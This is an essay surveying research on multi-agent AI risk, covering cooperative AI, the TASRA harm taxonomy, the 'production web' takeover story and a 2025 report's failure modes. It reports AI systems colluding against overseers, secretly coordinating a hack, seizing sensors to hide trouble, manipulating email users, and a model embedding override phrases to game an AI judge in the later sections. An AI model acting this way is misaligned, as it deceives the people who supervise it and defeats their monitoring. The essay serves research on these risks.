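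Suppose that six of the ten cars at a junction are from one maker, and their software agrees to follow one another through without leaving a gap. Each of the six saves one minute, and each of the other four loses two. The six improve their joint welfare by six minutes, but the ten cars together are two minutes worse off. The numbers are invented, but the definition of cooperation allows such a case because it includes only the welfare of those who cooperate.

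Coercion, which Dafoe and colleagues define as getting something from another party through threats or force, draws on the same abilities as cooperation. An agent that understands a partner's needs also understands a victim's weaknesses. Learning to make others believe its honest messages also makes it better able to deceive them. A device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too, as Clifton also warned.

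Designers also cannot simply remove coercion from cooperation, because contracts, like the fine at the well, depend on it. Competition is similarly difficult to remove, because rivalry between groups has plausibly driven many advances in cooperation within them and may be an effective way to train cooperative machines. But programs trained this way learn to defeat other teams as well as to cooperate within their own.

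*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* considers whether better cooperation among AI systems would do outsiders more harm than good. It proposes the "hypothesis that broad cooperative competence is beneficial", which holds that large and widely distributed increases in the ability to cooperate tend, on balance, to improve welfare broadly. It gives three arguments for this hypothesis.

The first reply is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. The direct benefits will plausibly outweigh the harm in total, but this depends heavily on the ability to cooperate being widespread. At the junction, the other four cars would need the same software, so that all ten could agree on an order. The reply is convincing where outsiders can join in, but weaker where they can't, as with the pedestrian waiting to cross or the third neighbour who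 draws her water with a bucket.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also argues that gains in coercive ability tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both take lessons, while gains in cooperative ability add up. The paper concedes that this argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats it relies on deterrence, and points out that the world has not seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons. That is one historical case, and deterrence can fail for the reasons Fearon gave for war. Cancellation also requires both sides to improve at about the same rate, and new technology rarely reaches everyone at once.

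The third argument is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities, states and a global economy. This is good evidence that cooperation helps a group survive. It is less clear that it helps outsiders, because a structure can spread by absorbing or defeating its neighbours, and larger states have fought larger wars.

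Dafoe and colleagues call the strength of the first argument an important open question and look for abilities that favour cooperation over coercion. Cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff, may be one of them, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Contracts may be another, since, unlike threats, they need the consent of everyone they bind. This requirement protects potential signatories but not third parties, who can be harmed by agreements such as a price-fixing cartel that all its members freely entered. A remedy for coercion may therefore do nothing to prevent exclusion, or even make it easier.

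Recent events make the objection harder to dismiss. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. The agents' ability to work together was part of the danger, and the company they attacked had no part in their arrangement. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis concerns widely distributed abilities, but it shows that such abilities can do harm before they become widely distributed.

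### From a map to a foundation

In May 2021, Dafoe and five colleagues made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary, *Cooperative AI: Machines Must Learn to Find Common Ground*. Three of the five came from the 2020 group, and the other two were Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. The six wrote that self-driving vehicles were gaining mastery of the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah read the commentary as a call for researchers to move from building autonomous systems to building ones that promote mutually beneficial joint action.

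The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit. An archived copy of the foundation's first page lists Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective trustees. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures, and Clifton, who works there, has since become a trustee of the foundation. The earliest grant the foundation lists is $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the foundations of cooperative AI.

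The foundation still worries about coercion, and its answer is *differential progress*, which means supporting research that advances cooperative abilities relative to those that are equally useful for deception or threats. Clifton and Sammy Martin gave a seminar on how to measure such progress in 2022. *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* defends a similar view. Its author was at first alarmed that the same abilities serve manipulation and extortion, but came to think that AI developers outside the field were producing those abilities anyway. The field's task would then be to promote their beneficial uses and suppress the harmful ones. This is a fair defence of studying existing abilities, but it is less reassuring about new ones that the research itself might create. The foundation still wants to fund research on whether differential development is possible.

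The Cooperative AI Foundation's priorities have moved away from those of the 2020 paper. Its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) gives preference to work on agents with different objectives, and generally excludes work on aligning one system with one person. Both choices follow from the emphasis on horizontal coordination. But coordination between autonomous vehicles, the 2020 paper's leading example, is now given as an example of a "narrower" application than the foundation hopes to fund. It prefers work that could help very large populations make decisions together, or prevent the most severe conflicts involving AI.

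Researchers also no longer take a system's preferences as given, as they did in 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives equally high priority to capabilities, meaning what a system can do, and *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do. Its *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* gives spite, vengefulness and attachment to a particular idea of fairness as examples. A self-driving car might have every skill it needs to merge smoothly and still be disposed to punish any driver who cuts in. Such a disposition is now something to measure, trace to its causes in training, and perhaps change. The foundation doesn't want pure altruism, because a system that always gives way is easy to exploit and few people would deploy it.

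Risk, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* discussed last, has also become central to later work. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a report in which Hammond and colleagues made collusion one of their three failure modes. In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, the research funder Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency, in offering up to $10 million for work on the dangers of many agents deployed by different parties. The call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the 2020 works by Dafoe and colleagues, Critch and Krueger, and Clifton among its forerunners. It also predicts that market forces will solve some of the problems and leave others, much as Critch had argued in 2020.

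The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) lists four areas. One is the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents use across platforms, which continues the earlier interest in commitment and institutions. Another is realistic test environments, and a third is how networks of agents become volatile or develop abilities that no single member has. The last is oversight and control, including methods for monitoring populations of agents already in use. Dafoe and colleagues had placed control outside the main focus of their field, as something for alignment researchers to work on when alignment fell short.

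## The 2023 taxonomy by accountability

Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, published in June 2023, starts with harm, which Dafoe and colleagues left until near the end of their paper. It sorts the ways AI could damage a whole society according to whose actions led to the damage, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

The paper appeared a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng, two prominent machine-learning researchers, had called for more concrete accounts of how such harm could happen. When Critch announced the paper, he called it partly a response to Bengio and Ng. He also hoped it would make the case for using logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks.

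An exhaustive scheme is ambitious because the subject is so broad. Critch and Russell call a harm *societal-scale* if it affects a society as a whole, and they include harms to individuals that are widespread enough. The term covers both extinction and systematic discrimination in hiring. It would also cover a dictator's permanent rule through unstoppable AI and a plague that someone designed with AI's help, neither of which had a place in Critch and Krueger's 2020 tree.

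### A fault tree for society

Safety engineers draw *fault trees* to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. The root of the tree is the event they want to avoid, such as a boiler overheating. Each branch tests a condition, for example whether the thermostat worked or whether the room was unusually hot. As in the 2020 tree, every case has a place if the answers at each branch include every possibility.

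*TASRA* classifies societal-scale harms from AI technology using a sequence of five yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. The first "no" determines the type of harm, and a harm with five "yes" answers is Type 6.

| Question | Type if the answer is "no" | Fictional stories |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | **1. Diffusion of responsibility** | Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, The Production Web |
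| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | **2. Bigger than expected** | Hate Speech Leak, The Indulging Advice Bot |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | **3. Worse than expected** | The Cynical Email Helper, The Corrupt Mediator |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | **4. Willful indifference** | Harmful A/B Testing |
| Are they primarily state actors? | **5. Criminal weaponization** (if "yes", **6. State weaponization**) | None |

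### Diffusion of responsibility

Type 1 covers harm from technology that many scattered people created, so that no one in particular is accountable for it. The dry well has this structure on a small scale. Critch and Russell give the May 2010 stock-market crash as a real example and illustrate the type with two invented stories.

In the shorter story, scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about a person from public and purchasable information. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders stop getting jobs, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them to the unemployed because unemployment predicts property crime. The algorithm takes in social media discussions of the arrests, and anyone who has been arrested finds it even harder to get work.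 Courts try to ban the practice on privacy grounds, but the information was already public. The algorithm's predictions look accurate partly because employers and the police act on them.

Here one part of humanity loses its economic and legal standing. The longer story describes how everyone might.

### The production web

AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without their involvement. One firm adds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

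At first, goods become cheaper, the average quality of life rises in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that insist on keeping human workers can't match their rivals' prices, so they fail. Meanwhile, automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight begin to trade with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a *production web*, a group of companies that can keep operating without input from outside the group.

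Conditions then worsen for people, too gradually for anyone to organise a response. Auditors learn little because the companies keep no records that a person could follow. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low. In the best case, people shut the web down and then endure decades of deprivation, possibly with famine. In the worst case, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can mount a defence.

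Critch and Russell analyse the story in four parts. AI spread while it was helping its users. People then gradually handed over control, because competition rewarded companies that worked faster internally and dealt with other fast companies. Humanity could not agree on when or how much to slow down. Once the companies no longer needed people as workers or customers, they had no reason to protect them.

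The process reinforces itself because fast companies prefer fast partners. A supplier that needs two days to get a manager's signature is a poor partner for a buyer that wants an answer within a second, so even a company that is willing to employ people loses business by doing so.

Critch and Krueger's economic displacement scenario already contained most of this, but it did not explain well why people couldn't simply cut off the electricity. The 2023 version attributes this to dependence. Critch and Russell compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees, some species of which lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree that feeds them. The paper also cites the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with the regulators.

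The proposed remedies for Type 1 are mostly institutional. One is to regulate algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. A regulator has to test food for lead because diners can't detect a small amount in one meal, but over years it causes mental health problems that can damage a whole society. Algorithms would need an equivalent of a food label, and the paper suggests adapting UML, a standard language for diagrams of software systems. It also cites the April 2023 testimony of Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, who urged the US Senate to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models. Finally, some institution would have to monitor how algorithms interact around the world and judge whether humanity could still shut down or redirect the economy they form.

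These proposals follow from the analysis, but a regulator with a view of the whole world requires the collective agreement that people in the story never reach. Critch and Russell recognise a version of this problem, pointing out that rules in only some jurisdictions may determine where harmful algorithms run without preventing them from running.

### The 2021 version

Critch had published the production web on 31 March 2021, in the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that several powers have advanced AI, rather than one. The post credits the economic displacement scenario of 2020 and the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2016 coined the phrase "ascended economy" for a network of companies that runs without humans.

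A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one member wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than the friend's. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised on the concept, explains in a comment under the username tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome of these processes better than particular firms do.

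*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* tells the production web story four times. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the original, companies abandon banks for digital currencies, but in the third version banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. The fourth version replaces ordinary companies with autonomous organisations that trade in a digital currency, and the takeover lasts months instead of years. All four end in human extinction. In each, competitive pressure causes whatever is slow to be replaced, no matter who runs it.

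If this is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, since another company's would take its place. Critch still thought it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give every system strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure. He also stressed that such processes can be good, and gave the possible example of a market in which firms compete to supply better regulation.

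Telling the story four times makes it vivid but doesn't show that the process is robust, because one author chose all four endings. Showing robustness would require evidence that competition keeps producing the same result even when people see it coming and resist.

### Did the machines have to be misaligned?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story depends on ordinary misalignment between each system and its owner. The 2021 text describes each company's objective as roughly "maximizing production". Christiano asked why any company would have that goal if its software were aligned with its shareholders, who want to live well and have no use for factories that build factories. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would see the danger and explain it to the board. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it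 worked on anything else.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A system that is 99.99 per cent reliable at each step is almost certain to fail somewhere in a million steps. In his scenario, the automated chief executive first checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the system to check less often. The system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards don't agree to stop together, and antitrust law may even prevent such an agreement. Each system has done what its owner asked, given what the competitors were doing.

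Christiano considered this a textbook case of misalignment. Alignment research exists to prevent a system from keeping its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what she really wants.

He also doubted that competition is strong enough to push people out, because keeping humans safe and comfortable would cost a rich economy very little. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95 per cent of their wealth while others reinvest 99 per cent, the owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. The estimate is about right if wealth doubles in each period before the owners take out what they consume. The others' wealth then grows by a factor of 1.98 per period and the owner's by 1.90. The economy takes between 13 and 14 periods to grow ten-thousandfold, by which time the owner has about 57 per cent of the original share but is still thousands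 of times richer.

Critch replied that the danger comes early, before anyone is that rich, and that groups interested only in power may cooperate with each other more easily than groups with complicated human values. Christiano saw no mechanism for this. He argued that an American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the cooperation that Critch's argument depends on.

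One of the other participants argued that honest AI advisers would tell the American and Chinese governments that everyone was about to die, and that a handful of powers have the strength and the motive to force a slowdown. Another based a counterexample on a war story in the same post. Two governments entrust military decisions to systems that sincerely try to help but bargain badly, and these systems make hair-trigger commitments that lead to a war nobody wanted. The first participant doubted that leaders would hand such decisions to systems so incompetent.

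Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that a race between cultures to give up control would cause extinction this century, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. He and Christiano eventually agreed that better alignment and better cooperation would both help, but still disagreed about which the next researcher should work on. Critch expected companies to pay for alignment themselves and wanted new people to work on bargaining, while Christiano thought alignment was the easier way to reduce this danger.

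A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he called similar in many ways. In both stories, automated factories mostly supply other automated factories, and people can't follow the economy. People cope by judging machines on results. When a financial adviser puts a client's money into a fraud, developers penalise the fraud in later training, and when drones fool one camera, the city installs a hundred more. Each repair teaches the machines to avoid anything that people will later recognise as trouble. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and make them report only good news, permanently. By then people are dead or powerless, and every machine has done what its developers trained it to do. Christiano commented that the story contains no machine that tries to help people but fails because of how the machines interact.

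The well example shows that harms of this type can occur without misalignment, because both sprinkler controllers serve their owners perfectly. The production web is a less convincing example. Its shareholders would die along with everyone else and could prevent this with a small sacrifice, so either their machines must hide the danger from them or they must fail to agree on the sacrifice. The second possibility isn't absurd, since neighbours do sometimes run wells dry, but it is harder to believe than the well example.

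The 2023 version is a little closer to Christiano's account. Critch and Russell replace "maximizing production" with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software has learned by imitating human business leaders. The software therefore pursues something other than the shareholders' welfare from the beginning, and Critch and Russell later call its objectives misaligned with human well-being.

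Both stories belong to Type 1 by the tree's first question, since neither has a unified group of creators. But accountability alone doesn't determine the remedy, because Christiano would correct what the machines are trying to do, and the remedies listed under Type 1 don't include alignment work.

### When the creators misjudge their product

Types 2 and 3 assume a unified group of creators that means no harm. In Type 2, the group doesn't expect the technology to have much effect on society. For example, a social media company trains a program to produce hate speech to test its filters. The program produces unexpectedly inventive hate speech, someone leaks it, and people who want to incite hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults".

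The second Type 2 story involves a chatbot that helps people with personal stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and hardly any regret. After its release as free software, more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to "get some distance" from what is stressing them. The trial had not recruited whole groups of friends. Now friends find that they have all received the same advice and are all thinking of leaving their jobs or courses. Many leave together, and unemployment rises.

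Critch and Russell suggest that AI systems should predict how large their effects will be and avoid large ones outside their own field, much as a therapist learns which parts of a client's life to leave alone. A system might predict its effects with its own model of the world, or respond to a measure of impact from a trusted outside body.

The paper also calls for *scope sensitivity*, meaning that a system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. A bot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunchtime walk, but if a million copies do the same, the park becomes unbearably crowded. Each copy therefore needs some idea of how many others exist, which requires at least a little communication. The idea is sensible but would not have helped with the chatbot in the story, because people could download it and use it offline.

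In Type 3, the creators expect a major impact but wrongly believe that it won't pose a substantial risk. In one story, an email assistant with over a billion potential users drafts replies and privately explains them to the user. It learns from whether people send its drafts, and people send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous. So it comments, for instance, that a friend might be jealous if she knew about another appointment. Over several years, users become secretive and easily offended. In another story, governments negotiate through mediation software that has learned to maximise its own use. It settles every small dispute but makes the treaties so complicated that nobody can manage without it, and trade slowly declines.

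Heavy use of a product is thus poor evidence that people benefit from it. Critch and Russell name three ways a system could get good feedback while harming its user. It could deceive her about how helpful it is, create problems that only it can solve (which they call *racketeering*), or prevent her from switching it off. Assistance games help with all three to some extent, because a robot trying to learn what its user wants makes its own evidence less reliable if it deceives her. But they can still fail if designers specify the game badly, and in their simplest form they don't cover technology that changes what the user wants.

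The paper then returns to the 2020 delegation labels, using single/single for the email assistant's relation to one user. For multi/single delegation, it adds that a plan to make one system good for society has to consider at least four players: the system, its creators, its users, and the rest of society. This last group includes the neighbour who draws water with a bucket, whom the 2020 labels left out. For multi/multi delegation, Critch and Russell say that researchers still need a good mathematical framework, since separate AI systems can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

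This discussion omits single/multi delegation without explanation, so it has no label for cases where a company's own AI systems coordinate badly. The nearest topic is scope sensitivity, but there the chatbot's copies serve different users, while Dana's three assistants all serve her.

### When the creators expect harm or intend it

In Type 4, the creators foresee a substantial risk and go ahead for profit or influence. In the paper's example, a company called X-corp automatically tests small changes to its product and keeps whichever ones attract more users. The testing system learns to make users cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing because nobody can understand the testing system, and no law requires X-corp to make it understandable.

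The product behaves much like the email assistant and the mediation software, but people inside the company have pointed out the danger. A Type 3 harm can thus become Type 4 without any change in the software. The remedies therefore address conduct through professional codes, laws, and regular reports on how a product affects its users' well-being. Technical research can contribute interpretability, because an auditor can't hold a company responsible for decisions that nobody can explain. Critch and Russell cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for building understandable models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

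Type 5 is criminal weaponization. The paper includes no story for this type because the possibilities are easy to imagine, such as someone adapting a program for delivery drones to carry explosives. Its example of prevention involves a tool that describes photographs. To keep people from using the tool to study individuals, the developers add a second program that rejects any picture of a person. A hacker could remove this check and run the rest. *Program obfuscation* would scramble the combined program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can separate its parts. Cryptographers have made progress on the theory, though in 2023 the methods were far too slow for practical use. Even a fast method would protect only tools whose developers had added a check, and would not stop criminals from building their own.

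Type 6 covers states, which may use AI in war, civil war or law enforcement. Obfuscation could keep some tools from states without strong laboratories, but it can't restrain a state that builds its own. Critch and Russell therefore look for ways AI could reduce the incentive to fight, though they call this a long shot. They describe a game in which Alice knows the goal of a video game, Bob has the controller, and an AI mediator called Medi suggests messages that Alice can send to him. Alice loses points if she writes her own message but not if she chooses one of Medi's, so Medi does well by suggesting useful messages.

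In the game as described, Alice and Bob want the same result, so it tests communication but leaves out the conflict that makes treaties difficult. The proposed next step is a version in which they have separate goals and Medi can offer them a contract. This raises a fairness problem, because a deal can appeal to both sides when their beliefs differ, even if it really favours only one of them, as with the department heads' plan for the large room. Medi may mislead Bob by proposing such a deal, but Bob may leave the negotiations if it refuses to.

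### The 2020 and 2023 trees side by side

The six types correspond quite closely to the five in Critch and Krueger's tree.

| 2020: fatal, unstoppable AI | 2023: any societal-scale harm |
|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Unrecognised prepotence | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Unrecognised misalignment | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Involuntary deployment | No type of its own |
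| Voluntary deployment | Types 4, 5 and 6 |

Both trees begin with the case with no unified creator. The newer tree divides voluntary deployment into three categories, which is useful because a negligent company, a gang and an army require different responses.

*TASRA* drops the 2020 category for involuntary release. Its diagram mentions a laboratory leak under Type 2, and the hate speech story is an example, but that type applies only if the developers thought their creation was unimportant. If a laboratory knows its system is dangerous, secures it carefully, and still loses it to thieves, the tree classifies the disaster as willful indifference, because the laboratory expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm. If the laboratory was developing a weapon for a government, the same theft counts as state weaponization, even though the state never used the weapon. Better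 security would help in both cases, which would have been clearer under the single 2020 category.

The name of Type 4 is awkward for careful developers, as it is for theft. The fourth question separates people who intend harm from people who don't, but no question separates careful developers from careless ones. Some of the executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were building the technology it warned about. If such a developer spends heavily on precautions and a disaster happens anyway, the answers put the case in the same type as X-corp's.

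### What exhaustiveness guarantees

Critch and Russell warn that a taxonomy can be exhaustive but useless. For example, sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every harm, but nobody would learn anything from it. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions.

The guarantee of coverage also depends on each question having an answer. The tree uses terms such as "unified", "major", "substantial" and "primarily", but the paper gives no thresholds for them. Two people could agree on every fact about the email assistant and still disagree about whether its maker expected a "substantial" risk. In a large company, the engineers may have expected one while the directors did not. As with the 2020 tree, people may disagree about which box the case belongs in.

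Types 2 to 6 require a creator with expectations and intentions, so cases without one go to Type 1. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case the other five types are not exhaustive. It closes the gap they had found in Yampolskiy's matrix, but it also groups very different cases. A stock-market crash that lasts minutes, a cycle of unfair arrests and the end of humanity through trade have little in common except that nobody was in charge.

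The paper's example of unfair arrests doesn't fit the first question very well. The question is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for *creating* the technology, and in the story a group of scientists seems to have done so. The harm comes from employers and police officers, who only use it. The diagram's description of Type 1 is broader, since it covers responsibility for the technology's "creation or use". The story belongs where the paper puts it if use counts, but if only creation counts, it probably belongs in Type 2, because the scientists didn't foresee what their algorithm would do.

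The same ambiguity affects crime. In the diagram, Type 5 is for criminals who create AI to do harm, and an unexpected repurposing of a research prototype is an example of Type 2. But the section on Type 5 is mostly about repurposing, and both of its opening examples, the delivery drone and a therapy program that someone alters to cause trauma, began as somebody else's harmless product. Both would fit Type 5 if a criminal who modifies a program counts as the creator of a new one, but that reading doesn't cover a criminal who uses a product exactly as it was sold. To place him, the tree would need separate questions about the technology's makers and its users.

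## What later classifications took over

Later authors often cite the works of 2020 and 2023, but they don't necessarily use the same categories, and two classifications can resemble each other simply because they describe the same dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, cites the earlier works, uses some of their categories, and elsewhere resembles them because it describes the same dangers. Four of its forty-four authors had worked on the agendas of 2020. Jesse Clifton wrote the one on conflict, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson helped write *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

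### Three ways for AI agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how far the agents' objectives agree and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' objectives | Do people want cooperation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | The same, or nearly so | Yes | Two cars make way for an ambulance on different sides and block it |
| **Conflict** | Partly shared, partly opposed | Yes | Agents that fish in the same lake empty it |
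| **Collusion** | Usually partly shared, partly opposed | No | Pricing programs at rival petrol stations keep prices high |

Agents have the same objective only if they rank all outcomes identically. Members of a team that wins or loses together share an objective, but two players who each want to win the same prize do not. People rarely agree so completely, though a developer can give any number of programs the same goal. Dana's three assistants serve only her and still double-book her, which is a case of miscoordination.

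*Conflict* has a broader meaning than usual: any outcome among agents with partly different interests where another outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. The two sprinkler controllers are in conflict by this definition, although neither attacks the other. Hammond and colleagues give an example close to the provisional bookings of Dana's competitors, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

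Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models manage a fishing lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Among fifteen models, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is out of date, though it is less clear that stronger models would share better. They expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, but they think conflict and collusion could get worse. In those cases the agents' objectives are at odds with what people want, and a more capable agent pursues its objective more effectively. Classifying risks by the number of humans and AI systems involved doesn't separate the problems that progress in AI may solve from those it may worsen.

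Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. In 2017, German petrol stations began using programs that set prices from data such as past prices, the weather and information about competitors. Researchers later found that adoption had raised margins by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets and by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude, though the evidence from margins is indirect.

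AI systems can collude even when they have the same owner. A company may use one system to check another's work, and the check fails if the two cooperate against the company. Critch and Krueger's term "single/multi delegation" covers both this case and Dana's use of three assistants, although Dana needs her assistants to work together and the company needs its systems not to.

The table leaves out completely opposed interests because they leave nothing to cooperate on. The boundary between the first two rows is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, defines conflict as failure to cooperate *due to* differing goals. If two drivers with slightly different goals crash because neither knew what the other would do, that would not count as conflict under this definition. The full text is consistent with this in practice, since it allows miscoordination between agents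 whose interests are not quite identical.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues add seven *risk factors*, which are mechanisms that can bring these failures about.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Some agents know things that others don't know or can't believe | A buyer can't trust the seller of a good used car, so no sale takes place |
| **Network effects** | A small change in one agent or connection can change the whole group | One malicious image passes instructions from agent to agent through a network of up to a million |
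| **Selection pressures** | Training and users' choices favour harmful traits | Contests in which one agent's loss is another's gain favour spiteful agents |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Two pricing bots on Amazon drive a biology textbook to $24 million |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make believable promises, or they bind themselves to a mistake | A system for automatic retaliation responds to a false alarm |
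| **Emergent agency** | A combination of harmless systems has abilities or goals that none has alone | Several agents each carry out one innocent step in making a dangerous chemical |
| **Multi-agent security** | Links between agents create new openings for attack | An agent tricks the AI system that supervises it |

Most of these factors can lead to more than one kind of failure. Missing information can cause assistants that share a goal to double-book Dana, or cause states with different goals to go to war. Hammond and colleagues say the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete.

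Five of the thirteen case studies fall under one or more risk factors but none of the three failure modes, because the problem is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability, not their objectives. Critch and Russell designed their tree to have a place for every case. Hammond and colleagues gave up that guarantee, so they didn't have to force the five cases into categories that don't explain them.

The arrangement looks a little like Critch and Krueger's second tier, the social conditions that make disaster more likely, but the resemblance is probably accidental. The 2020 conditions are features of society, such as a race between developers, while the 2025 factors are mostly properties of the agents and the connections between them.

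### Experiments with drivers, editors and reviewers

For three of the case studies, Hammond and colleagues found no suitable historical event or earlier result, so they ran their own experiments. The first simulated two vehicles on a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. The team fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by training them further on narrower sets of examples. One set covered American driving rules, under which drivers make way by moving right, and the other covered Indian rules, under which they move left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene in words, and each fine-tuned model then chose a move for its vehicle, such as changing lanes or keeping its speed. The team counted a run as a failure if the two moves blocked the ambulance.

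The specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised GPT-3.5 models. Each specialised driver followed a rule that works well when everyone follows it, and neither could tell the other which rule it was using.

The experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen on real roads. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. It also lacks a comparison with two drivers given the same American training, which would have shown how much of the increase came from clashing conventions and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

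In Critch and Krueger's terms, the delegation is multi/multi if different people own the cars and single/multi if one taxi company owns both. The ambulance is stuck either way, but the remedy depends on the number of owners. A taxi company can install one rule in its whole fleet, while separate owners need an agreement or a law.

The second experiment tested how well facts were preserved through a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the original questions from the new version, and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

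The average loss was around five percentage points per rewrite, so a test of one model on one article might have raised little concern. The case fits none of the three failure modes, because the models had no conflicting goals and nothing to agree on. The case study's title refers to spreading "falsities", but a wrong answer could mean either that the rewritten article contained a false statement or only that it had dropped a detail, as a humorous version for teenagers might well do.

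For the third experiment, the team fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 synthetic texts in styles such as emails and news articles. The texts mentioned that certain phrases can make a language model abandon its instructions. The team then asked the model to write film reviews that would score as high as possible on a scale from 0 to 10. When the prompt said that another language model would score the reviews, about 4 per cent of them contained such a phrase and received a score of 1,000. When the prompt said that people would score them, the model never tried this.

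Nobody had asked for the trick, although the training texts had described it. Further training that rewarded high scores soon made the attempts more frequent. The result matters for any plan to have AI systems supervise each other, because a supervisor that isn't colluding can still fail if the system it supervises has learned to fool it.

### What Hammond and colleagues credit, and what they drop

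Hammond and colleagues name a 2019 paper by David Manheim as the work most similar to theirs. It explains multi-agent failures through over-optimisation, in which a model's behaviour diverges from what people intended.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" calls Clifton's agenda highly relevant but says that it prioritized research directions over the risks themselves. Clifton still clearly influenced the paper's content. He had taken two explanations of costly conflict from Fearon, private information and unreliable promises, and both reappear among the paper's seven risk factors, again with a reference to Fearon. Clifton also co-led the part on conflict and contributed to the parts on both of those factors.

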